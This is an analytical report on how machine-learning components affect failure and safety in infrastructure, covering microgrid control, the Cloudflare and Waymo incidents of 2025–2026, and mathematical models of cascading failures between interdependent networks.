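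**Energy management** coordinates the generators, batteries and loads. A central system can monitor the whole microgrid, but if it fails, everything that depends on it fails too. Local controllers respond faster and can keep working without a central system, but they need reliable communication to coordinate with each other. Some researchers propose a compromise in which a supervisor monitors the whole microgrid without interfering with the local controllers.

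Energy management also involves deciding whose power to cut first in a shortage. A model that learns these priorities from old data may keep protecting a former clinic that is now a warehouse. Gazos and colleagues point out that such choices are social as well as technical, because they favour some customers over others.

### An illustration: new solar panels

The following example is invented. It shows how one change could pass through all three functions if each used a learned component.

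A village microgrid needs 800 kW at noon. A gas generator supplies 500 kW and a solar farm 300 kW. Then residents install rooftop panels that produce another 200 kW, and nobody tells the team that maintains the models. The microgrid now needs only 600 kW from the generator and solar farm, but the forecasting model still predicts 800 kW because that was the usual figure in its training data, so the energy management system schedules both as before.

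The extra 200 kW flows out to the main grid, which absorbs it easily. So far, the forecasting error has only wasted some of the village's gas. But in the fault detector's training data, power flowed outwards only when there was a fault on the main grid, so the detector classifies the flow as a fault and puts the microgrid into island mode.

| Stage | Supply (kW) | Demand (kW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
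| Before the new panels | 800 | 800 | Balance |
| After the new panels | 1,000 | 800 | 200 kW flows to the main grid |
| In island mode | 1,000 | 800 | Frequency rises by 5 hertz per second |
| After all the solar power disconnects | 500 | 800 | Shortage of 300 kW |
| After the battery starts and some customers lose power | 550 | 550 | Balance, with 250 kW of demand unmet |

The battery is already full, so it can't absorb the surplus. The frequency reaches 51.5 hertz in 0.3 seconds, before the gas engine can throttle back. If the solar inverters are set to disconnect at that frequency, all 500 kW of solar power drops out. The battery can deliver only 50 kW, so the energy management system cuts off 250 kW of customers according to its learned priorities. The meters record a demand of 550 kW. If someone later retrains the forecasting model on that reading, it will learn demand reduced by a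 power cut as normal lunchtime demand.

A conventional relay set to open whenever power flows outwards would have made the same mistake, but an engineer could have checked its setting before the panels went up, just as the limit in Ariane 5's software could have been checked. A test of the learned detector on the old grid, however, would have shown it to be accurate. Several ordinary precautions would also have stopped the chain, such as having the detector check the voltage, which drops sharply in a real fault, or having the operator keep some room in the battery.

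### Does AI loosen the coupling or tighten it?

Gazos and colleagues conclude that each of the three functions, considered alone, tends to loosen the coupling. Forecasting gives warning, fault detection isolates a damaged section, and energy management can cut less important loads first. This corrects the common assumption, dating back to Perrow, that more automation means tighter coupling.

They expect the opposite when several learned components are layered. Energy management then depends on the forecast and the fault detector, which also depend on energy management, and an error in one can set off a cascade. In the illustration, separating from the main grid was meant to protect the village, but it removed the only thing absorbing the surplus. They add that hazardous states could build up through unforeseen feedback even if every module works reliably.

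They looked for research on this and found none. The proposals they reviewed dealt with energy management in isolation and did not consider that the forecasting and fault detection it relies on might also use AI. This gap is probably the study's most useful finding, though their method may have exaggerated it. They searched using the names of individual functions, which favours papers about one function at a time.

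Later research has only partly filled this gap. In *MARL2Grid-TR*, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) write that earlier work on learned grid control had focused mainly on single agents. They worked with transmission operators to build a simulated test in which several learned agents control substations and generators. Researchers can use it to study how learned controllers affect each other, but agents that share control differ from a forecaster, a fault detector and a scheduler that depend on one another's output.

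### Two kinds of adaptation

Gazos and colleagues distinguish adaptive operation from adaptive restructuring. In adaptive operation, the system responds to events it was designed to handle, such as a cloudy afternoon. Adaptive restructuring requires people to retrain the model or redesign the system in response to events outside that design, such as the new rooftop panels.

Learned components can be very good at adapting to changing conditions, but their output alone often does not show when conditions have changed enough to require retraining. Once people know about the change, retraining may still be quicker than reconfiguring a conventional model by hand, especially if they have a digital twin, a detailed simulation of that particular grid. They can also prepare a forecasting model for a wider range of conditions by training it on data from similar regions with more extreme weather before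 adjusting it to the local grid.

The study recommends several countermeasures, which we can apply to the village:

- Map how the modules depend on each other and on other equipment, and keep the map up to date. The operator would then know that new panels affect both the forecast and the fault detector.
- Balance central control with local devices that can respond quickly by themselves.
- Keep a substitute for important controllers, such as a conventional program that can take over energy management.
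- Provide a safe way to stop, after which people examine what happened before anyone retrains a model. This would keep the false reading of 550 kW out of the training data.
- Check at each retraining whether the system's goals have changed, including whose power to cut first.

The paper also advises designers to ask first whether AI would plausibly improve at least one of the five descriptors. If not, designers should state their real reason for using it, such as lower costs. This is sensible, because a cost saving might not justify adding a new way for the power to fail.

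These recommendations come from a desk review of papers published between 2015 and July 2022. The reviewers ran no experiments and measured no failures. Their descriptors also have no numerical scale, so two analysts could classify the same microgrid differently, as happened with air traffic control in the dispute over Perrow's theory. The study is useful for deciding where to look for problems, but it doesn't show how extensive they are.

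### Can a model now tell when it is unsure?

Largely because of a method called conformal prediction, the review's finding that neural networks could not yet reliably estimate their own uncertainty is now too strong. An engineer takes the model's forecasts for days it did not train on and finds the error that, say, 80% of them stay within. If this is 30 kW, the engineer adds a band of 30 kW either side of each new forecast. About 80% of outcomes should then fall inside the band, whatever kind of model produced the forecast.

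This works only if new days resemble the old ones. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that the bands become too narrow when hard cases become more common. Newer versions widen the band after outcomes fall outside it. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) cites research on European electricity markets with changing conditions, where this correction raised the share of outcomes inside the band from about 74% to the intended 80%.

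Forecast bands with a good long-run average can still be poor at particular hours. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compared six self-correcting methods on half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales. All of them kept between 92.7% and 95% of outcomes inside the band. But one missed seven times in a row, over three and a half hours, and another had an infinite average width because some of its bands had no limit. In *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025), existing bands for renewable power were too narrow in the early morning and evening and fairly wide around midday, so a single correction for the whole day did not suit them.

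In the village, a self-correcting band would widen after a few sunny days, which would be a useful signal to retrain the model. The band would not have helped at noon on the first sunny day, because it adjusts to a change only after values have fallen outside it.

### Can a model adapt to a changed grid?

The claim about retraining has held up better. *GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network that calculates voltages and power flows across a grid. IBM Research's *From vision to reality* reports that it handled grids with as many as 20 lines, transformers or other components out of service, more accurately than the simplified method operators often use for speed. Training it beforehand on 100 other grids halved the data it needed to adapt to a new one. But performing well on an entirely unfamiliar layout without further training "remains an open challenge".

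The developers tested the model on a year of data from Hydro-Québec's transmission network. They still recommend running it alongside a conventional solver, which recalculates any case where the model's answer breaks the laws of power flow or looks critical. The solver resembles the substitute controller that Gazos and colleagues proposed, except that it checks the model continually instead of stepping in only after the model fails.

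### What field trials have found

When the review appeared, learned control of microgrids existed mostly in simulations, and much of it still does. Salaorni, Restelli and Trovò (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids*, found that a learned controller managed a microgrid better than fixed rules, but they simulated the storage system, using real data from Italy. Fonseca, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Control of Renewable Energy Communities using AI and Real-World Data*, also simulated the control, using data from real homes. The simulated control cut daily peak demand by 9% and energy costs by 5% in a community of four homes.

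Simulated gains can disappear on real equipment. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, examined a learned controller for the heating network of a research factory in Germany. In a 90-day simulation, it lowered costs from 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour under the existing rules to 7.2, and kept the water slightly closer to the required temperature. In three days of real operation, it cost slightly more to run than the rules, and the temperature shortfall was 3.5 degrees, compared with 1.1 under the rules. Yet the simulation had matched the factory's measured gas and electricity use to within about 6%. The trial was short and the two controllers started from different conditions, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The controller remained stable, and a fallback controller would have restored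 the old rules if the temperature had left its permitted range.

Other heating and cooling trials have gone better. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a learned controller that ran a real building's cooling for two months and improved temperature control by 68% over the best set of rules, without using more energy. The same review cites an earlier survey in which only 11% of studies of learned building control included tests in a real building. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), a controller trained in a digital twin ran a real home without further training, although the twin did not accurately reproduce the warmth of sunlight. Buildings are easier to test in than microgrids, however, because they warm and cool slowly, while a microgrid in island mode may give a controller less than a second to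 respond.

Sandia Lab News' *As data-center demand grows* describes a trial on a microgrid at Texas Tech University, where an AI-based system forecasts supply and demand, coordinates devices and responds to disturbances. Voltage there usually runs about 5% too high. The researchers ran the system for one day and left it off for another, and the voltage was closer to its proper value with the system on. They had already tested it in the laboratory with delayed messages, a problem that simulations tend to miss. The trial shows that the system can work, but it was far too short to reveal rare failures.

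The longest-running example comes from a grid much larger than a microgrid. Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, uses an AI tool that predicts how much balancing power the country will need and then activates it automatically. Steiner writes in a company post, *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, that the tool began by advising operators, who were sceptical and seldom used it. It went into full automatic operation between January and May 2025, and operators now monitor it and regularly check its results. The forecast and the action that depends on it are parts of one automated process, which is close to the layering that worried Gazos and colleagues.

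The post describes the tool's benefits and mentions no failures, although the agenda of Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting* (2025) lists a talk called "Optimizer under Stress". The Swiss balance is difficult to forecast. CSEM's *From solar generation to balancing* (2025) describes a separate model, built by a Swiss research centre, that cut the error in the next forecast by 25%. It anticipated only 33% of the switches between surplus and shortage, so a forecast of that kind gives operators no extra time before about two-thirds of them.

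Neither the Swiss nor the Texan account describes a test in which engineers deliberately fed a wrong forecast to the part that acts on it. Such a test would directly address the gap in the literature and be inexpensive to run in a simulator. There may still be time to do it before these systems become common in microgrids. Jhala and colleagues describe many of the AI capabilities that microgrids need as "not yet commercially mature" and aim to bring them to roughly the pilot stage by 2031.

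## Which recent failures fit the pattern, and how do they weigh against the gains?

The village microgrid was an invented example, and most of the experiments so far took place in simulators. Real incidents are harder to judge. Many systems that fail today have a learned component somewhere inside them, but this doesn't make the component responsible. Three tests help to sort the cases:

- The specification test: did each part do what its specification required?
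- The interaction test: did the harm depend on the parts affecting one another?
- The substitution test: would a conventional component in place of the learned one have prevented the harm?

An incident that passes every test supports the full claim about machine learning. If it fails only the substitution test, it is an interaction failure that happened to include a model. The substitution test needs the most judgement, because nobody can rerun an accident with a different part. The replacement must also do the same job as the model, since removing the model altogether would prevent its failures but lose its benefits.

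### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. Its Bot Management service scores each page request with a machine learning model, and website owners can use the scores to block automated visitors. On 18 November 2025, much of the network returned error pages for about three hours. In a post-mortem the same day, Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a file that the model needs.

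The file lists the model's features, the traits of a request that the model uses to make its prediction. A database query builds a new version every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database permissions. Users already had indirect access to a second set of tables underneath the main ones, and the change made this access explicit so that engineers could control individual queries more precisely. The query that built the feature file retrieved the columns of a table without specifying a database. This was safe as long as the results included only one database. After the change they included two, and the file filled with duplicate rows.

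The software that runs the model reserves memory in advance for at most 200 features. The model used about 60, so the limit seemed generous, but the new file exceeded it. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, although going from about 60 features to more than 200 is more than a threefold increase.)

The effect on a website depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy software handled its traffic. The new version could not handle the error and crashed, so visitors saw error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots then turned away many real people, while websites that ignored the scores were unaffected.

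Engineers were introducing the permission change gradually, so the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that already had the change. Every five minutes, the network might recover or fail again. Internal faults rarely behave like this, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page also went down by coincidence, even though it runs entirely on other companies' equipment. The engineers stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had restored most traffic by 14:30 with an older copy. A backlog of login attempts then slowed the customer dashboard for most of an hour, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

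Most of the parts worked as instructed. The database gave accurate answers, the query returned what it was written to return, and the limit stopped an oversized file from using too much memory. The exception was the code that crashed, which the programmers had written as if this error could not occur. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services, accordingly summarised the cause as a "component-level failure" in bot management. But the outage clearly depended on how the parts interacted. The permission change would have been harmless if the query had named its database, and a higher memory limit would have made room for the duplicates. Sending the same file everywhere turned a local fault into a common-cause failure.

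Replacing the model would probably not have prevented the outage. A list of handwritten blocking rules that Cloudflare refreshed every five minutes and loaded into a fixed amount of memory could have failed the same way. The model's calculations played no part in starting the outage. This was also not a case of entanglement, since nothing had changed how the model weighed its inputs.

The model contributed indirectly. It depended on an automatically generated data file that Cloudflare had not checked as strictly as files from its customers, though it has since promised to. The zero scores were also harder to notice than a crash because they looked like ordinary output. Still, the outage is much better evidence about interaction failures than about machine learning.

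### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis there that use machine learning to interpret their surroundings. Waymo designed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In uncertain situations, a car may also send a confirmation request to a remote employee and wait for the answer. Waymo reported a few days later, in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests had created a backlog.

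Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quoted outside experts who suspected a different cause, that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to the remote staff. The two causes need different remedies, because a second mobile network would not shorten a queue.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They operated without notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, employees or emergency workers had to retrieve it. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

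The delays also affected emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 separate incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third car before more crews could get in. Emergency dispatchers, who were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold.

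### How a queue turns caution into gridlock

Suppose, for illustration, that the cars send 16 requests a minute and the remote staff can answer 10. The backlog then grows by 6 requests a minute, and each new request waits until the staff have answered everything ahead of it.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Delay for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 10 | 60 | 6 minutes |
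| 20 | 120 | 12 minutes |
| 30 | 180 | 18 minutes |

If *a* requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer *c*, the queue after *t* minutes is (*a* − *c*)*t*, and the delay is the queue divided by *c*. If requests drop to 4 a minute after half an hour, the queue shrinks by only 6 a minute and takes another 30 minutes to clear. This may partly explain why San Francisco received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

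Fleet size matters too. If each car sends one request every 50 minutes, 800 cars send 16 a minute, but 400 cars send only 8, which the same staff could handle. No test of a single car would reveal this threshold. Waymo wrote that it introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

The table slightly overstates the backlog for a fleet of fixed size, because a waiting car sends no further requests. With 800 cars, the queue would level off at 300 waiting cars, each delayed by half an hour. But stalled cars can block other cars and cause new requests, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculated that poor handling of a long queue could make delays spiral beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Clearing a jam may require helping one particular car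 first, which is difficult if the company's system treats every car as independent.

### Does the blackout fit?

This incident comes closest to passing all three tests. The substation failed, but the cars largely behaved as Waymo had designed them to, and so did the remote staff. In a report by Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said it did not look like a software failure in the cars and called it an "operational management failure". The harm also depended on interaction. Hundreds of cars that depend on the same small group of people can obstruct a city, even though one car waiting a few minutes at a junction is only a nuisance.

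The substitution test is harder to apply here because nobody sells a driverless car that can interpret a busy street without machine learning. The realistic substitute is a human driver, who doesn't need remote help at a dark traffic light, so a fleet of ordinary taxis would have avoided this queue, though not the congestion from the blackout itself. The learned component was part of the reason for the queue, even if one blames the staffing plan and the fixed rule about when to ask for help, neither of which is learned. Waymo had that rule as a safeguard because its cars' software sometimes had low confidence about what to do.

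Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. Both changes address the interaction directly without requiring a better driving model.

Officials still lack some of the information they need to judge whether this is enough. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo admitted at a state conference on 9 January 2026 to a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo released the number of stops three weeks later. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a post by the county's transport authority (SFCTA), reports that the company apologised at a city hearing in March but declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars.

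In April, California adopted rules that address two of the problems from that night. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. The department also set standards for remote staff.

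### Waymo on closed freeways

Waymo's trouble on freeways in 2026 has quite different results on the tests, despite the similar headlines. The company had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that it suspended them in May and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

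On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter describes both events in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways and called the incursions an imminent hazard to public safety. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), one of the department's reasons was that the pattern had continued despite the earlier restriction and repairs.

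Waymo extended the pause to its freeway services in other states. It told reporters that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The cars can return to California's freeways once the company shows that they reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

These incidents fail the specification test, because a driverless car is supposed to stay off a closed road. They also don't require interaction, since a single car in a work zone can kill a worker. The simplest explanation is a component failure, in which the driving software was not good enough at recognising closures.

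Three cars made the mistake at the same closure, which is a common-cause failure if their shared software misread the scene in the same way. Road crews arrange cones and signs for human drivers, who can infer what an unusual layout means. Layouts change from night to night, so distribution shift is a plausible cause, but the public accounts do not establish what the software got wrong.

Human drivers also enter work zones by mistake. We do not know how many closures the cars handled correctly, or how often people fail at the same ones, so we cannot tell whether human drivers would have done better. The repeated incursions do show that Waymo's first repair was inadequate.

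### The outages of November 2026

In the same month, a run of outages hit the United States. Microsoft's email and office services failed, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights across the country for more than four hours, and customers of several large banks reported problems. The Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested on television that AI could be responsible. In *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*, Edwards quotes his comparison to altering a house: "when you change one thing in a house, everything else starts changing". Mullin attributed the idea to a technology expert and argued that programs which write and repair their own code could overwhelm older systems.

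The commentator Gary Marcus made a similar claim in *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting* (2026). He proposed three ways AI could contribute: inexperienced people using it to write faulty code, AI agents with unrestricted internet access, and attackers who exploit AI systems. All three are possible, but he cites no incident report linking any of them to a particular outage. He also acknowledged that one failure on an earlier list, at the rail company Amtrak, had turned out to be a separate matter.

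The affected organisations blamed internal technical problems and denied that cyberattacks or rogue AI had caused the failures (Cooper, 2026, *Trump faces criticism as allies press the White House for answers*). The director of national intelligence said the government believed that security upgrades were taking longer than planned and running into unexpected difficulties. The FAA's failure came from unstable legacy equipment. People inside the administration also quietly criticised Mullin's theory (Stan, 2026, *Mullin faces internal criticism over outage claims*).

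Companies have an interest in denying that their AI caused an outage, so their statements are not conclusive. But anyone who blames AI has to identify a change that an AI system made, show that it led to the failure, and explain why the same change would have been safer if a human programmer had made it. Mullin and Marcus did none of this. If the official explanation is correct, the failure came from an interaction between new software and old systems that could occur without AI. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* on 18 November that officials had not yet satisfactorily explained the causes.

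Outages happening in the same week is weak evidence that they share a cause. If the public pays attention to 200 large services and each has one serious outage a year, nearly four would occur in an average week, and some weeks would have many more by chance. A nationwide halt to flights is much rarer than this and deserves its own investigation, but the fact that it happened in the same week as a banking outage does not show that the two are connected.

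### What the safety record shows

Waymo also provides some of the best evidence that learned components can make infrastructure safer. The company compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune). They also had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

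Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, expresses the same comparison as 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. Together with the 82% figure, this implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025.

An outside study supports the direction of this result. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group. Companies report even trivial contacts involving their driverless cars, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore used the description of each driverless crash to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met or possibly met that standard.

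By this standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and 81% fewer injury crashes. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. Results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

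The study has limits. Judging which crashes a person would report is subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree or all three had to discuss the case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt. This makes the injury figures look better but affects the overall crash rate less. Waymo's cars did not drive on freeways during the study, so the researchers excluded freeways for human drivers as well. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result can't be used to assess the regulator's concern about freeways. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so older miles may not describe the current cars.

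Even with these reservations, the evidence of fewer crashes on city streets is strong. Figures of this quality are scarce for other infrastructure. The companies behind the ENEOS distillation column and the Swiss balancing tool reported steady operation, but they did not publish failure rates from before and after the change.

### Average safety and simultaneous failure

A city cannot infer from a low crash rate how many cars might stop at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of 800 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on any given evening. The breakdowns could be independent, or they could all come from one shared cause, so that either every car works or none does.

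| | Independent breakdowns | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stopped cars per evening | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance that at least 10 cars stop on the same evening | About 1 in 70 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cars stopped if the shared cause occurs | Not applicable | 800 |

The two fleets have the same average number of breakdowns per car, but they affect the city very differently, because a tow truck can deal with one stopped car in an evening but not with 800. Fog or ice can also cause trouble for many human drivers at once, but those drivers do not all depend on the same software or remote staff. Shared software also has the advantage that a company can correct a fault in its whole fleet with one update.

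The two risks also need different evidence. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles, and a count of 64 is usually enough to estimate a rate to within about 25% either way. But how well we can estimate a fleet's behavior in a citywide emergency depends on how many such emergencies it has been through, regardless of mileage. If a fleet handled five without trouble, its true chance of failing in the next one could still be as high as 45%, because a fleet with that chance would get through five in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

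Crash statistics leave out harm that doesn't involve a collision, such as the ambulance's 40-minute delay in San Francisco. The city's filing listed no death or injury from the delays, so Waymo's safety gains are far larger than the known harm so far from its stalled cars. The worry is about a worse emergency. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman called the blackout "a shot across the bow" and said an earthquake would have been a problem.

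Suppose, as an invented example, that a fleet prevents 500 injury crashes a year and has a 1 in 20 chance each year of obstructing the response to a disaster. The obstruction would have to do as much harm as 10,000 injury crashes to cancel the gains on average. That is a high bar, and it counts against banning the cars because of the blackout. The queue is still worth repairing, because an alert for surging requests lowers the risk in a disaster without making ordinary days less safe. Officials may also reasonably give extra weight to harm that arrives all at once, when hospitals and fire crews are already overloaded.

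### What incident records leave out

Investigators mostly learn about interaction failures from records kept for other purposes, such as the emergency records that San Francisco's dispatchers and fire crews use in their responses. City officials wrote that their count of 42 incidents was too low, especially for blocked buses and trams, because employees had put service ahead of paperwork. The officials also found it hard to separate the effects of stalled cars from those of the blackout.

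Companies hold much of the missing detail. Waymo voluntarily disclosed its total number of stops, but the city had no access to their locations or individual durations, so it could not tell whether the cars had stopped mainly on quiet streets or outside fire stations. Cloudflare published an unusually full account of its outage, including the line of code that failed, but that account also came from the company itself.

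Errors can enter as figures pass from one document to another. The transport authority's post on the March hearing refers to over 1,500 stalled Waymo cars, but Waymo reported 1,593 stops among 829 cars. The national crash data also contained duplicates. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records and found only 977 separate incidents, because companies had filed updates and more than one firm had sometimes reported the same crash.

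Successes are even less likely to be recorded. The public knows about the 7,000 dark signals only because Waymo chose to mention them. Nobody published a similar count for closed freeways, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the 13 incursions before the recall. Perrow similarly complained that nobody visits the plants where the same conditions led to no accident.

Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most driverless companies, because Waymo was the only one whose mileage the researchers could use. California's April rules require companies to report miles travelled, system failures and immobilised vehicles. Researchers could use those figures to compare how often different fleets crash or get stuck.

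## How does a failure spread from one infrastructure to another?

Two infrastructures can fail together through a cascade or a common cause. In a cascade, a failure in one system causes a failure in another that depends on it, as when a power cut stops the pumps at a waterworks. In a common-cause failure, both systems fail for the same reason without affecting each other, as when a flood reaches both the substation and the waterworks. The two types need different remedies, because a backup generator at the waterworks would keep the pumps running during a power cut but wouldn't help if a flood damaged the pumps.

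Machine learning can add to both risks. A model that needs another company's data creates a new dependency, and a model that many companies buy from one supplier creates a new way for them to fail at the same time.

### Four types of dependency

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, distinguish four ways in which infrastructures depend on each other. Penn State World Campus, which teaches the scheme in a course on health care systems, reproduces their definitions and examples:

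- **Physical:** each infrastructure needs something material that the other produces. A coal-fired power station needs the railway to deliver coal, and the railway needs electricity.
- **Cyber:** an infrastructure needs information that arrives through a communication network. Computerised control of power grids and rail freight works this way.
- **Geographic:** one local event can damage several infrastructures because they are close together. An example is a bridge with a power line and a fibre-optic cable slung underneath.
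- **Logical:** the link works in some other way, such as through people's decisions. Cheap petrol may send holidaymakers onto the roads and cause traffic jams.

Geographic dependency is a common-cause risk. Traffic on a bridge has no effect on the data in a cable that the bridge carries, but a collapse would cut off both at once. The other three types of dependency can carry a cascade from one infrastructure to another.

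A learned component mostly adds cyber dependencies, often on top of older physical ones. For example, a water company that starts using a forecast of electricity prices to schedule its pumps now depends on the forecast as well as on electricity. If many water companies use the same forecast, their pumps may all start in the same hour, when the predicted price is low, and strain the grid.

The four types do not easily describe two companies that share a model but exchange nothing. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, warn that shared software and common models can spread failures along paths that a map of physical dependencies does not show. A single fault can affect two utilities that use the same model, much as it can affect the power line and the cable under the bridge, even if the utilities are a thousand kilometres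 apart.

### Two networks that need each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, built a mathematical model of a cascade between two networks. Their example is a power network controlled by computers that need its electricity. The model works as follows:

1. Both networks have the same number of nodes. Links join the nodes at random, and each node has *k* links on average within its own network.
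2. Each power node depends on one communication node, and vice versa. If one partner fails, so does the other.
3. Some power nodes fail at random, and their partners fail with them.
4. The losses break the power network into fragments. Only the nodes in the largest connected part keep working. The rest fail, along with their partners.
5. The communication network has different links, so the new losses break it up in different places. More nodes fail there and take their partners in the power network with them.
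6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until nothing else fails.

A single random network whose nodes have *k* links on average keeps a large connected part as long as more than 1/*k* of its nodes survive the initial loss. The threshold is 1/*k* because each surviving node has on average *pk* links to other survivors, where *p* is the surviving fraction, and a large part can hold together only if *pk* is above 1. For two interdependent networks, the threshold is higher, at about 2.455/*k*. If each node has four links on average, a single network therefore keeps a large connected part until only 25% of its nodes are left, but the pair collapses if fewer than about 61% survive.

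We can use their equations to follow the cascade for *k* = 4. The table shows the share of nodes still working in two cases.

| Stage | Half the nodes survive at first | 70% survive at first |
|---|---|---|
| After the initial loss | 50% | 70% |
| After the power network breaks up | 40% | 65% |
| After the communication network breaks up | 25% | 59% |
| After the power network breaks up again | 13% | 57% |
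| After the communication network breaks up again | 0% | 56% |

In the first case, the losses destroy both networks, although they would have stopped at 40% in a power network without such a partner. In the second, they level off at about 56%.

The collapse is also more abrupt than in a single network, where the working part shrinks gradually to nothing as the initial loss grows. With two networks and four links per node, about 31% of the nodes still work at the threshold, and a slightly larger initial loss leaves no large working part.

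Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, which are nodes with many links, can make a pair of interdependent networks more vulnerable to random failures, even though they make a single network more robust. A hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it. For the same average number of links, a network with hubs also has more nodes with very few links, which are easily cut off.

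These results depend on harsh assumptions. A node that loses its partner fails immediately, although many real control systems have backup batteries. Every node outside the largest connected part fails too, although a microgrid in island mode would keep working.

### Connections can also stop a cascade

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models connections that let networks share load. Units of load arrive at random nodes, and each node can hold as many units as it has links. A node that exceeds its limit passes one unit to each neighbour, which may overload them in turn.

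In simulations of two linked networks, raising the chance that a node had a link to the other network from 0.05% to 7.5% made a cascade through more than half of one network 70% less likely, because the other network absorbed some of the load. With still more links, large cascades became more common again. The neighbouring network could pass on its own overloads, and the extra links let both networks hold more load, which fed larger cascades.

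The best number of links for one network was not the best for all of them. When links were added to protect individual networks, those networks had more small cascades, and the largest cascades across the whole system grew.

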